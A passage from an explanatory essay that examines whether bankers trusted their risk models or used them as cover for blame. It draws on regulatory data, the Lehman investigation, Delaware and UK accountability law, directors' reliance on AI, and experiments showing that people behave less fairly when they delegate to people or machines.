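| | Reported value-at-risk | Multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | $100 million | 3 | $949 million |
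| Understated by a fifth | $80 million | 3 | $759 million |
| Understated, with the highest multiplier | $80 million | 4 | $1,012 million |

The bank immediately saves $190 million of capital. Even the highest multiplier would later leave it needing only $63 million more than if it had been honest. It would also face questions from supervisors and might lose permission to use its model, but a bank that is short of capital today may accept those risks.

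A bank with low capital might also have more exceptions without anyone having tampered with its model. Banks typically estimate volatility from the past one to three years of data. If the assets a particular bank holds fall in price, the bank loses capital, and it has more exceptions because its value-at-risk stays too low until the data include enough of the recent price changes.

Begley and colleagues tested whether incentives mattered by using a threshold in the penalties. A bank faces no penalty for up to four exceptions in a year, but a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Banks that expect to exceed four anyway have less reason to avoid further exceptions. Banks with four to seven exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those with two or three.

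The test assumes that the banks just above the line didn't have much worse models than those just below it. That is hard to check because the group above the line had only 24 observations in the whole sample. The link between low capital and exceptions was also strongest when the financial system was under stress, which is when banks most need capital but also when models that banks haven't manipulated fail most often. Banks probably did understate their risk to save capital, but models that were slow to react could account for part of the effect.

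These data show little sign that banks understated their everyday trading risk during the boom. From 2002 to 2006, they averaged only 0.09 exceptions per quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, which suggests their value-at-risk was too cautious. But exceptions can't reveal a tail risk before it happens. A mortgage security whose price hardly moves can cause no exceptions for years, then many in a few weeks. At UBS, whose main risk measure had ignored the super-senior tranches, the number of exceptions in a quarter ranged from none to 25.

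Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A day on which a bank loses ten times its value-at-risk counts as one exception, just like a day on which its loss barely exceeds the figure. Trading losses can be large, as when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by Bruno Iksil, known as the London Whale.

### Choosing a more convenient model

A bank can lower its value-at-risk without breaking any rules, because regulators let it choose how to simulate losses and how many years of data to use. A bank that uses only calm years will usually report less risk than one that includes a crash. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues similarly found that banks with less capital raised their value-at-risk less when markets had recently been volatile.

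*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) came closest to testing whether banks follow their models only when it suits them. Sizova collected reports of model changes at 17 banks between 2002 and 2019 and, where she could, worked out whether each change would raise or lower the bank's required capital. Banks with more exceptions were less likely to report switching to a model that gives higher figures. If they wanted accurate models, they should have been more likely to switch, because a bank that has had many exceptions has learned that its model understates risk.

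One would expect this if banks valued their models for saving capital. But Sizova had to rely on the changes that banks chose to disclose, and a bank could have corrected its model without announcing it. A bank might also have kept a poor model for practical reasons like those that kept quants using the Gaussian copula.

### One loan, several estimates

Several banks often share a large loan to one company. In the United States, regulators collect each bank's estimate of the probability that the company will default, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates for the same borrower at the same time. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for each loan.

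Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a bank's loans, estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by up to 1 percentage point. For a typical loan, that could change the required capital by about a third.

Banks with little capital may simply be more optimistic, which would explain both their low risk estimates and their low capital. Plosser and Santos therefore checked how each bank's estimates changed as its own capital changed, and found that the estimates still fell when capital fell. Constant optimism wouldn't explain this, although banks might have become more optimistic as their capital fell.

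They also compared banks' default estimates with the interest rates the banks set on loans they led. The estimates explained the rates less well at banks with little capital. As in Germany, these lenders seem to have used information that wasn't in the figures they gave regulators.

But banks can disagree about a borrower without any of them cheating. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues linked differences between banks' estimates to their credit models and private information as well as to their incentives. Plosser and Santos's result is suspicious because the banks with the most to gain gave the lowest estimates. Even that is not quite clear-cut, because some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital.

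The German loan data begin in 2008 and the American data in 2010. They show how banks behaved once capital depended on their estimates, but they can't show whether executives distorted the mortgage models that banks relied on before the crash.

### Lehman's risk limits

Lehman Brothers' managers overrode the bank's own risk limits while the crisis was developing. Anton Valukas, the lawyer appointed by a bankruptcy court to investigate Lehman's collapse, found that the bank had "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls" (CNNMoney, 2010). He later told Congress that Lehman had responded by raising the limits, according to Courthouse News.

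One of these limits covered what Lehman called its risk appetite, the amount it thought it could lose without endangering its employees' pay or its shareholders' returns. According to a blog post by the training company Financial Training Partners, a chart in Valukas's report shows that Lehman exceeded this limit in the last two quarters of 2007 and raised it in the first quarter of 2008.

Lehman's managers therefore failed the test of accepting unwelcome results. But they may still have believed their model, because a limit is the amount of risk a bank is willing to take, not an estimate of how much it has taken. Suppose a model estimates that a bank could lose $4 billion when its limit is $3.5 billion. Executives who raise the limit to $4.5 billion may believe the estimate and want to take the risk anyway.

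Valukas's findings partly support this interpretation. International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits* reports that he wrote that Lehman consciously decided to "double down" in 2007, hoping to profit from investing against the trend. Richard Fuld's large remaining shareholding also suggests he believed in the bet. If so, Lehman's managers took the risk because they expected it to pay off, and the limits did little to stop them.

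Leaving positions out of a risk calculation is more suspicious than raising a limit, because it hides the risk from anyone who relies on the total. Until June 2008, Lehman's calculation of how much risk it was taking omitted some of its largest risks, according to the same post by Financial Training Partners.

Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn, had significant gaps too. *Valukas' Lehman post-mortem reveals flaws in stress testing* reports that these gaps led the bank to take excessive real estate risks that it might otherwise have avoided. This claim assumes Lehman's managers would have acted on worse results, which is doubtful given how they treated their limits. Courthouse News reported that Lehman also failed three stress tests that American regulators assessed before it collapsed.

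Whether the omissions were a form of cover depends on who knew about them. A director who approved a higher limit without knowing the total was incomplete could have trusted that total. An executive who knew large positions were missing could not have believed that the total measured the bank's whole risk, but may still have thought the missing positions were safe.

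## Did relying on a model protect executives from blame?

When a bank loses money after following its risk model, its executives can blame the model. Shareholders and regulators may then struggle to hold anyone responsible, because so many people helped build, approve and use it. This protection could give executives a reason to rely on a model they doubt.

### How a model shields a decision

Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to keep $10 billion of AAA mortgage securities.

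1. The bank's quants build a model and note that its data cover only years in which house prices rose.
2. A committee approves the model and files the note in an appendix.
3. The regulator accepts the model for calculating the bank's capital.
4. The risk department sends the chief executive a one-page summary with a low risk figure and no note.
5. The chief executive lets the desk keep the securities.

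If the securities then lose $3 billion, each party can defend itself truthfully. The quants can say they disclosed the weakness, the committee can say the regulator accepted the model, the regulator can say banks are responsible for their own models, and the chief executive can say the summary showed no danger.

The chief executive in this example has deniability because the note never reached them. If the summary had included the note, and a committee of twelve had voted to keep the securities, the chief executive could not have claimed ignorance. But the chief executive could still have relied on diffusion of responsibility, by saying that twelve people had made the decision together.

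The two defenses need different remedies. If every warning went to the chief executive, the chief executive could not deny having been warned, but the twelve would still share responsibility for the decision. Making the chief executive solely responsible would fix that, but the chief executive could still say that nobody had mentioned the note.

### What did the British inquiry find?

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of British politicians, concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that senior bankers had used two defenses. Their main excuse was ignorance, which the Commission said "was not always accidental". It wrote that senior executives knew nobody would punish them for what they couldn't see, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who couldn't claim ignorance said that everyone had taken part in the decision. The Commission called this the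 "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which a group of passengers commits the murder together.

This is a strong official statement that bankers wanted deniability, but the Commission was describing failings and abuses across the whole industry, including the manipulation of the Libor interest rate and the mis-selling of insurance to borrowers. Risk models weren't its main subject. An executive might avoid learning that sales staff were cheating customers and still sincerely trust the bank's risk figures.

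The Commission, however, blamed the damage done by risk models on ignorance among senior managers and regulators, "coupled with excessive faith in the application of mathematical precision". Excessive faith is a form of genuine trust, but the Commission didn't say whether the ignorance was also deliberate.

The Commission also described how responsibility became diffuse without anyone necessarily planning it. Many banks used a system called "three lines of defence", in which front-line staff, risk and compliance officers, and internal auditors each help control risk. The Commission thought the system had blurred responsibilities and turned much of the work into box-ticking. Regulators had encouraged banks to adopt it, so its use is poor evidence that executives wanted to avoid blame.

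Regulators could also help protect executives from blame. The Commission criticized regulators for relying too much on complex models and for accepting narrow compliance with rules as proof that a bank was prudent. A bank could then treat the regulator's approval as a reason not to examine the risk.

The law firm CMS cautioned in *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (CMS Law-Now, 2013) that the inquiry was a contribution to debate by parliamentarians and "not authoritative". It added that recent misconduct had heavily influenced the Commission. The Commission's claim that executives chose to remain ignorant is therefore a serious judgment by people who questioned many witnesses, but not a finding about any particular executive's state of mind.

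### Why didn't banks run severe stress tests?

In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, recalled hearing a banker explain the problem before the crisis. The Bank and the UK's financial regulator had invited firms to a seminar and asked what shocks they used in their stress tests. The shocks were very mild, and the officials asked why.

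The other bankers in the room looked down at their shoes when one replied that individuals and teams had "absolutely no incentive" to run severe tests and show them to management. If a severe shock came, the banker said, they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs. The government would also have to rescue the bank, since others would be in the same trouble.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trader expects a $500,000 bonus in a normal year and nothing after a severe shock, which has a 2 percent chance of happening. Without a stress test, the expected bonus is $490,000. If management halves the trader's position because of a severe test, and the bonus halves too, the expected bonus falls to $245,000. The test would help the trader only if it saved the bonus or the job when the shock came, and the banker at the seminar thought it wouldn't.

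The banker was describing people who had nothing to gain from knowing about a danger, which is different from wanting an excuse. Their lack of interest is still convenient for senior managers, who never receive alarming test results that they would later have to explain. Bad incentives further down the bank can therefore leave a chief executive genuinely unaware of a danger.

Haldane later saw something closer to strategic cover. The authorities asked banks to estimate the effects of a severe recession, and some replied that a new test would take months. Banks normally ran such tests once a year to satisfy the capital rules. Haldane concluded that they had used stress testing to manage regulators rather than risk, and called it "regulatory camouflage".

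But he also gave an explanation consistent with genuine trust in the models, which he called disaster myopia. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is, and bank models built on recent data also underestimated the risk. UK economic growth varied only about a quarter as much between 1998 and 2007 as it had over the long run. British banks had to simulate a shock of the kind expected once in 25 years. The worst growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4 percent, whereas the average once-in-25-years result in data going back to 1857 was −3.8 percent. A bank that relied on the recent figures in good faith would have prepared for a much milder recession than the longer record suggested.

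Haldane's anecdote is valuable because the banker spoke before the crisis, when there was no loss to excuse. But Haldane told it in February 2009, after governments had begun rescuing banks, and he didn't name the banker. One remark can't show how common this attitude was, although the others' silence suggests the remark didn't surprise them.

Banks could also use models to describe losses as bad luck. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much prices normally vary. Haldane pointed out that if price changes followed a normal distribution, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. The simpler explanation was that the model was wrong.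 Viniar may just have been repeating what the model showed, but anyone who judged the losses by that model would have thought Goldman extremely unlucky.

### Can ignorance be a strategy?

The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the deliberate use of ignorance. In *Making a buck in a blind man's world*, McGoey (2012) argued that silence about the risks let people in finance continue profitable business before the crisis, and that claiming ignorance helped them avoid liability afterwards. Davies and McGoey (2012) called ignorance "an institutional alibi" for financial actors.

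In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) examined the case of Ketek, an antibiotic that American regulators licensed and researchers later linked to liver failure. McGoey suggested that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to know least about a drug. This makes it more plausible that bankers did the same, but banking and medicine have different rules and penalties.

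McGoey admitted that strategic ignorance is hard to measure or prove. Executives who succeed at it will have few incriminating documents, but so will executives who knew nothing. If an investigator treats missing evidence as a sign of cunning, no executive can prove their innocence.

An executive can avoid a report on purpose only if they suspect what is in it. Suppose two chief executives never ask for a severe stress test. One has heard that it would show a ruinous loss, while the other is sure the bank is safe and thinks the test would waste money. Only the first is seeking deniability. The second's confidence is motivated belief if it comes partly from welcoming the bank's profits.

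McGoey blurs this distinction when she quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair, who said it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The man Sinclair describes may really not understand, in which case he has no hidden knowledge to deny and his excuse is honest, even though his pay caused the mistake.

### What protection did American law give?

Many large American companies, including Citigroup, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers or other experts. *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a teaching text from H2O, explains that directors can't verify every detail they receive, but their reliance must be reasonable.

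Oklahoma has a parallel law, which Slone (2026) quotes in full. It protects directors who rely on another person only if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's competence, and only if the company chose the person with reasonable care. Under such a rule, a director could normally rely on a value-at-risk figure from a qualified chief risk officer, but a director who knew the figure was false would not be relying on it in good faith.

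The law distinguishes, in principle, between directors who trusted a model and those who used it as cover. But shareholders who sue have to prove what a director knew, which is usually the hardest part of the case.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a company, under a doctrine named after the *Caremark* case. They must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by never setting up a system for reporting risks or by consciously ignoring warnings from the one they had.

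Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors after the bank's subprime losses. In February 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law, dismissed all but one of their claims. Chancellor Chandler wrote that they were trying to make directors pay for decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company", as Troutman (2009) reported. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, the court accepted that directors must watch for employee misconduct. But directors aren't personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk unless they act in bad faith.

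The court let the shareholders pursue only one claim, that the directors had wasted the company's money by approving a $68 million package for Charles Prince when he left.

The court dismissed the claims against Citigroup's leaders before trial because the shareholders hadn't alleged enough facts to suggest bad faith. It never decided what the leaders believed, so the ruling doesn't show that they were sincere. Directors who understood the mortgage risk and honestly judged it worth taking would have been protected too.

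The decision did show that directors had little to fear. Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm whose lawyers appeared in the case, concluded in *In re Citigroup* (2009) that shareholders would find it "extraordinarily difficult" to win a similar claim. That is still broadly true. On August 13, 2026, the same court dismissed claims against Boeing's directors over a door plug that blew out of a jet in midair in January 2024. The court reaffirmed that directors must make a good-faith effort but need not be infallible, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026).

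Under these rules, directors may be liable if they ignore a warning, but usually not if they never receive one. Refusing to have a reporting system would also suggest bad faith, so they are safest with a respectable system that produces few warnings, such as a risk model that treats $50 billion of super-senior tranches as adding almost no risk. Directors would benefit from such a model whether or not anyone had chosen it for that reason.

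### Can directors rely on AI in the same way?

Thompson Coburn's *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, 82 percent of whom had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months.

The law firm Goodwin doubts that an AI tool's answers qualify for the same legal protection as an expert's advice. *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that the rule protecting directors who rely on information assumes someone is accountable for it. Directors can question an officer or an outside expert, who has duties and a professional reputation to protect, but an AI tool has neither. Goodwin also doesn't think the tool's raw output naturally counts as a company record. The firm advises directors to test the output and treat it as one input among several.

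An article on the legal site Mondaq reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the law. AI isn't a "person" who can exercise professional judgment, so directors must rely on the people who use and check it rather than on its output.

By that reasoning, the Gaussian copula didn't qualify either. Before the crisis, however, a bank's directors normally got a model's results from a risk officer, and the law protected their reliance on the officer. A director who asks a chatbot about a merger may have no such person to rely on. If the company has an employee approve every AI answer, it restores the human expert required for that protection, but it also gives the director another person to blame.

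Existing law may be able to handle reliance on AI. The legal scholar Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI changes how directors prove good faith but not the standard they must meet. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts, unless that reliance is blind. Directors don't need to understand how an AI system works internally, but they should make sure someone tests it and reviews it regularly.

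Matera also thinks directors should watch for signs that a monitoring system is failing. If an AI fraud-detection system suddenly raises fewer alerts, fraud may have fallen, or the system may be missing some of it. Directors who learn that it is missing cases and do nothing could be acting in bad faith. This would close part of the gap in the older rules, because a drop in alerts could count as a warning.

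European scholars Montagnani and Passador (2026) want a stricter rule, arguing that opaque systems weaken the case for courts to defer to directors' judgment. According to Board Agenda (2026), they would protect only directors who engage critically with AI and record their reasons for relying on it. Directors who never questioned the output would lose protection, but those using AI as cover could still keep it by asking good questions and recording respectable reasons.

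These are the opinions of lawyers and academics, not court rulings. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed the problem in a May 2026 lecture but was careful not to settle it, according to Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026). So directors can't safely assume that an AI system's advice will protect them.

### Were any top executives punished?

In Britain, the Parliamentary Commission found that penalties were few and rarely reached the very top of the banks. Regulators struggled to act against individuals because firms had made decisions collectively. One exception was Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at HBOS, a bank that nearly collapsed in 2008. The Financial Services Authority fined him £500,000 in 2012 and banned him from senior jobs in the industry.

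American regulators penalized some senior executives for what they had told investors. In 2010 the SEC accused Citigroup of reporting $13 billion or less of subprime exposure in its investment bank while leaving out more than $40 billion, mostly super-senior tranches. Gary Crittenden, its former finance chief, paid $100,000 to settle his part of the case without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The same year Angelo Mozilo, who had run the mortgage lender Countrywide, agreed to pay $67.5 million, also without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC had accused him of reassuring investors while criticizing the company's loans in internal e-mails.

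These American cases suggest that "our model showed that the tranches were safe" is a much stronger defense against a charge of poor judgment than against a charge of misleading investors about how many tranches the bank held. Whatever the model showed, investors might have wanted to judge the risk for themselves.

Executives also faced consequences outside the courts. Prince lost his job, and the Parliamentary Commission accepted that some bankers' reputations had suffered badly. Relying on models didn't save executives' careers, though it may have helped them keep their money.

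### The Senior Managers Regime

The Parliamentary Commission wanted bank executives to have "an incentive to know what is happening on their watch". It proposed a set of rules that would attack both defenses:

- **Diffusion of responsibility.** Banks would assign every key responsibility to a named senior person. That person would keep it even after delegating the work or sharing the decision with a committee.
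- **Deniability.** If a regulator successfully acted against a bank, the responsible person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Executives who had avoided learning about a danger would find this difficult.

The Commission also wanted to make reckless conduct by senior bankers a criminal offense and to delay some of their pay for up to ten years.

Britain introduced a version of these rules for banks, the Senior Managers Regime, in March 2016. Parliament dropped the most aggressive part, which would have made executives prove their innocence, so regulators must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. This is fairer to executives who did their jobs properly, but it restores some of the protection that executives get from a confusing record.

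A case at the bank TSB shows how the regime can limit executives' reliance on other people's assurances. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had relied on the supplier's assurances about its own readiness without making sure that TSB had checked them well enough. The same reasoning could apply to an executive who accepted a risk model's results too easily, but Abarca's case concerned a computer system, and he wasn't the chief executive.

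It is harder to say whether the regime has changed how executives behave. A small number of fines could mean that executives have become more careful or that regulators rarely enforce the rules. A critic quoted by Starling (2023) argued that accountability regimes and other reforms had failed to fix banking culture, citing the collapses of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Neither was a British bank, so their collapses are weak evidence about the British rules. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, partly to reduce its cost to firms.

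### Was the excuse also a motive?

Executives who benefited from the excuse did not necessarily seek it. Banks have good reasons to employ specialists, hold committee meetings and summarize long reports, so even a bank run entirely by honest people would do these things. Its executives could still cite these practices to excuse themselves after a loss.

The protection could have influenced executives only if they expected it. None of them could have counted on the Citigroup ruling, which came after the losses. But Delaware law already protected directors who relied on experts, and judges had long described oversight claims as very hard to win. Directors with competent lawyers probably knew this in 2005. They may not have thought about it when they approved a trade, particularly if they believed the trade was safe.

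Because executives did face penalties, avoiding blame is less convincing as their only motive. An executive who expected a disaster would also have expected to lose their job and much of the value of their shares, and protection from lawsuits would have done little to make up for those losses. The protection could have mattered more to an executive who thought disaster unlikely but possible. The bonus gave such a person a reason to continue, and the excuse of having relied on a model made the remaining risk easier to accept.

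Changes in the law offer a better test of executives' motives than whether the excuse worked. If executives had been avoiding information to protect themselves, those who came under the Senior Managers Regime should have started asking more questions. Researchers could compare how often executives at British banks requested severe stress tests before and after 2016, using banks in other countries to account for general changes in regulation. An increase would suggest that deniability had been part of the problem, though executives might also ask more questions just to have a record of asking. Laboratory experiments can control much more precisely who gets the blame.

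For a particular bank, investigators need records from before the loss:

| Record | Suggests genuine trust | Suggests strategic cover |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a severe stress test | The executive asks for the test and passes on the results | The executive cancels the test after hearing that the result will be bad |
| Drafts of the risk summary | The risk team drops a warning without telling the executive | The executive tells the team to drop it |
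| Minutes and earlier messages | The committee really debates the decision | The executive decides privately, then asks the committee to approve it |
| Advice from lawyers | The executive asks what the bank must disclose | The executive asks how to avoid officially learning something |

The timing of a decision is important evidence in all of these cases. An executive may cancel a test innocently because it costs too much, but probably isn't innocent if the cancellation came an hour after an alarming phone call. A deleted warning is weak evidence unless investigators know who deleted it and why.

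AI may make such records more common. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, had bought an American studio and would owe up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT for a way out of the deal, according to *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying* (Gioino, 2026). Krafton then dismissed the studio's three top executives. In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Krafton's stated reasons were a pretext for avoiding the payment and gave the studio's chief executive his job back. The judge cited extensive evidence generated by AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026).

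The case didn't involve a risk model, but it shows how a conversation with an AI system can preserve evidence of a motive that an executive later denies. A chat log could show whether a bank executive asked if a model was accurate or asked how to present its results so that the board wouldn't object.

Executives may become more careful about the records they leave. Goodwin warns directors that courts may be able to obtain their AI prompts, and recommends deleting AI records regularly unless the company must keep them for a lawsuit. It also advises boards to keep approved minutes as the only official record of a meeting. Companies have legitimate reasons to do this, since directors may speak less freely if they expect a court to read every word. But if a bank's losses appear only years later, routine deletion may already have removed the evidence of what its executives believed.

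## Do people hand over decisions in order to avoid blame?

Bank records rarely show whether executives relied on a risk model because it would protect them from blame. In a laboratory, economists can give two groups the same choice, expose only one group to possible punishment for it, and see whether that group hands the choice to someone else more often.

An experiment might show that blame shifts to whoever makes the final decision. People who delegate can benefit from this shift without having sought it, so a finding that they expected it and delegated for that reason would be much stronger evidence of strategic cover.

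### Delegating an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, looked for both effects among students in Zurich. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the others must accept the split. Each group of four had 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The dictator could give everyone 5 points, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player and 1 point each to the two others, the receivers. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split and couldn't refuse to decide.

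One of the receivers could then give up 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players. The table shows how many points receivers took away on average.

| | From the dictator | From the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Dictator delegated, second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator delegated, second player chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
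| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating spared the dictator more than two-thirds of the punishment for the same unfair split, even though the dictator could have guaranteed a fair one. It was also the most profitable choice. Second players chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, so a dictator who delegated could expect

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) ≈ 5.93 points

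Choosing the unfair split directly earned only 4.73 points on average after punishment, and choosing the fair one earned 4.80.

To find out whether dictators delegated to avoid punishment, Bartling and Fischbacher ran the same game with other students and no punishment. Only 17 percent of dictators delegated (6 of 35), compared with 56 percent (20 of 36) when receivers could punish them. The share who chose the unfair split themselves was 66 percent without punishment and 17 percent with it. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in delegation. If the threat of punishment didn't discourage anyone from delegating, it caused about 70 percent of the delegation in the game with punishment.

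Another group played ten rounds of the game with punishment, changing partners each round. Delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, but receivers didn't start punishing it more. The dictators seem to have learned that delegating was to their advantage, while the receivers kept blaming the second player.

The dictators had to give up control to get this protection, and most of the second players they delegated to chose the fair split. An executive often knows a model's result before deciding to rely on it, and so gives up less control for the protection. Oexl (2013) tested a similar situation in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, where dictators could delegate to a person who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers still punished these dictators less than those who chose an unfair outcome directly, and they blamed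 the powerless intermediary.

### How do observers divide the blame?

Bartling and Fischbacher suggested that people blame each player according to how much that player's action raised the chance of the unfair result. Suppose receivers expect 20 percent of dictators to choose the unfair split themselves and 50 percent to delegate, and expect 60 percent of second players to be unfair. Before anyone acts, the chance of an unfair split is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Delegating raises it to 0.6, and the second player's unfair choice then raises it to 1. The dictator's share of the blame is therefore

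(0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 percent

and the second player's is 80 percent. This measure explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment. A measure of the players' intentions explained 29 percent, and a measure of how unequal the result was explained 21 percent.

By this reasoning, a chief executive who hands lending decisions to a model known to approve almost everything should take most of the blame for bad loans, because handing them over practically settles the result. But the receivers in Oexl's study blamed an intermediary who couldn't have prevented an unfair outcome. Observers may therefore blame the executive less than the measure suggests, especially if they don't know how the model works.

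Bartling and Fischbacher also tested an impersonal intermediary, which is closer to a model than a person is. Some dictators could delegate only to a computerized die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 points when the dictator chose the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the punishment by about a third, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a person. Thirty-nine percent of dictators used the die, fewer than delegated to a person, though that difference could be due to chance. A risk model might protect its users better than a die because its output seems like a reason for the decision.

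Having someone else announce a decision may also give limited protection. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting Blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients how money had been divided, and the recipients punished both.

### Selfishness when nobody can punish it

A few of Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators delegated even when nobody could punish them, so blame from others can't have been their reason. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), players repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, either directly or through agents they hired. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

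Players tended to choose the agents who would give the least, according to a summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. A player could therefore keep nearly all the money without personally choosing to give so little. A bank's board could do something similar by promoting whichever trading head reports the highest profit and never discussing how much risk to take.

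Hamman and colleagues measured how much recipients received but did not measure whom they blamed. Their results show that acting through agents can make people more selfish, but the players may have wanted to avoid feeling responsible rather than to avoid other people's anger.

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found that people also become less generous when the link between their choice and its result is unclear. In the basic game, a player could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and give the other person $5. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), most chose the even split. In another version, two players chose at the same time, and a third person lost out only if both were selfish. Each player was then much more likely to choose selfishly. This is a simple case of diffusion of responsibility, because either player could have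 prevented the harm but neither could have caused it alone.

Kuang and colleagues also let some players choose without knowing how their choice would affect the other person. These players could find out for free by clicking a button, but many didn't, and fair choices became less common.

To see why someone might not click, suppose the $6 option is equally likely to leave the other person $1 or $5, and the $5 option leaves them the other amount. A player who doesn't click can take the $6 and truthfully say that both options give the other person $3 on average. A player who clicks has a 50 percent chance of learning that being fair will cost $1. Someone who would feel obliged to be fair therefore saves 50 cents on average by not clicking. A completely selfish player saves nothing, because they would take the $6 either way.

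People who avoid information may have a conscience. If the same is true in banks, an executive who avoids a severe stress test may be someone who would feel obliged to act on the result. An executive who didn't care about the danger could read the result and carry on as before.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which kept the players' choices secret even from the researchers. The players therefore weren't just trying to look good to the researchers, and seem to have been protecting their own opinion of themselves rather than seeking deniability.

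### Does a machine make cheating easier?

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what happens when people give a machine a task that tempts them to cheat. They recruited 597 Americans online, showed each ten die rolls, and paid 1 cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained an extra 25 cents.

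Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple computer program in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

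To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they could ask for more profit and leave the machine to work out the false reports. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they didn't have to spell it out. But honesty also fell with explicit rules, by more than they had expected, which suggests that delegating encouraged some cheating even when the instructions were clear.

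The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Changing the labels at the ends of the dial didn't change the result, but that doesn't rule out careless choices. This problem affects the comparison between explicit rules and training examples less, although someone choosing at random among the three sets of examples would have picked the honest one a third of the time.

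This experiment shows what people do with a vague instruction, but not whether they would seek one out. In a second study, Köbis and colleagues let 801 people choose between reporting the rolls themselves and delegating to a machine. People who delegated through the dial were again much less honest than those who wrote rules. The researchers expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions through the dial, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. However, each participant was offered only one method, so nobody could choose the dial over explicit rules.

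Köbis and colleagues found that participants who could see how different agents had reported past die rolls preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This resembles an executive picking a risk model because it gives convenient results. But dishonest agents also earned participants more money, so the choice doesn't show that they wanted someone to blame.

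In further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In the die game, they did not request significantly more cheating from the AI than from the humans. In another game, they had to report earnings that were subject to a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. They told human agents to declare 85.0 percent of the earnings on average and AI agents to declare 82.9 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

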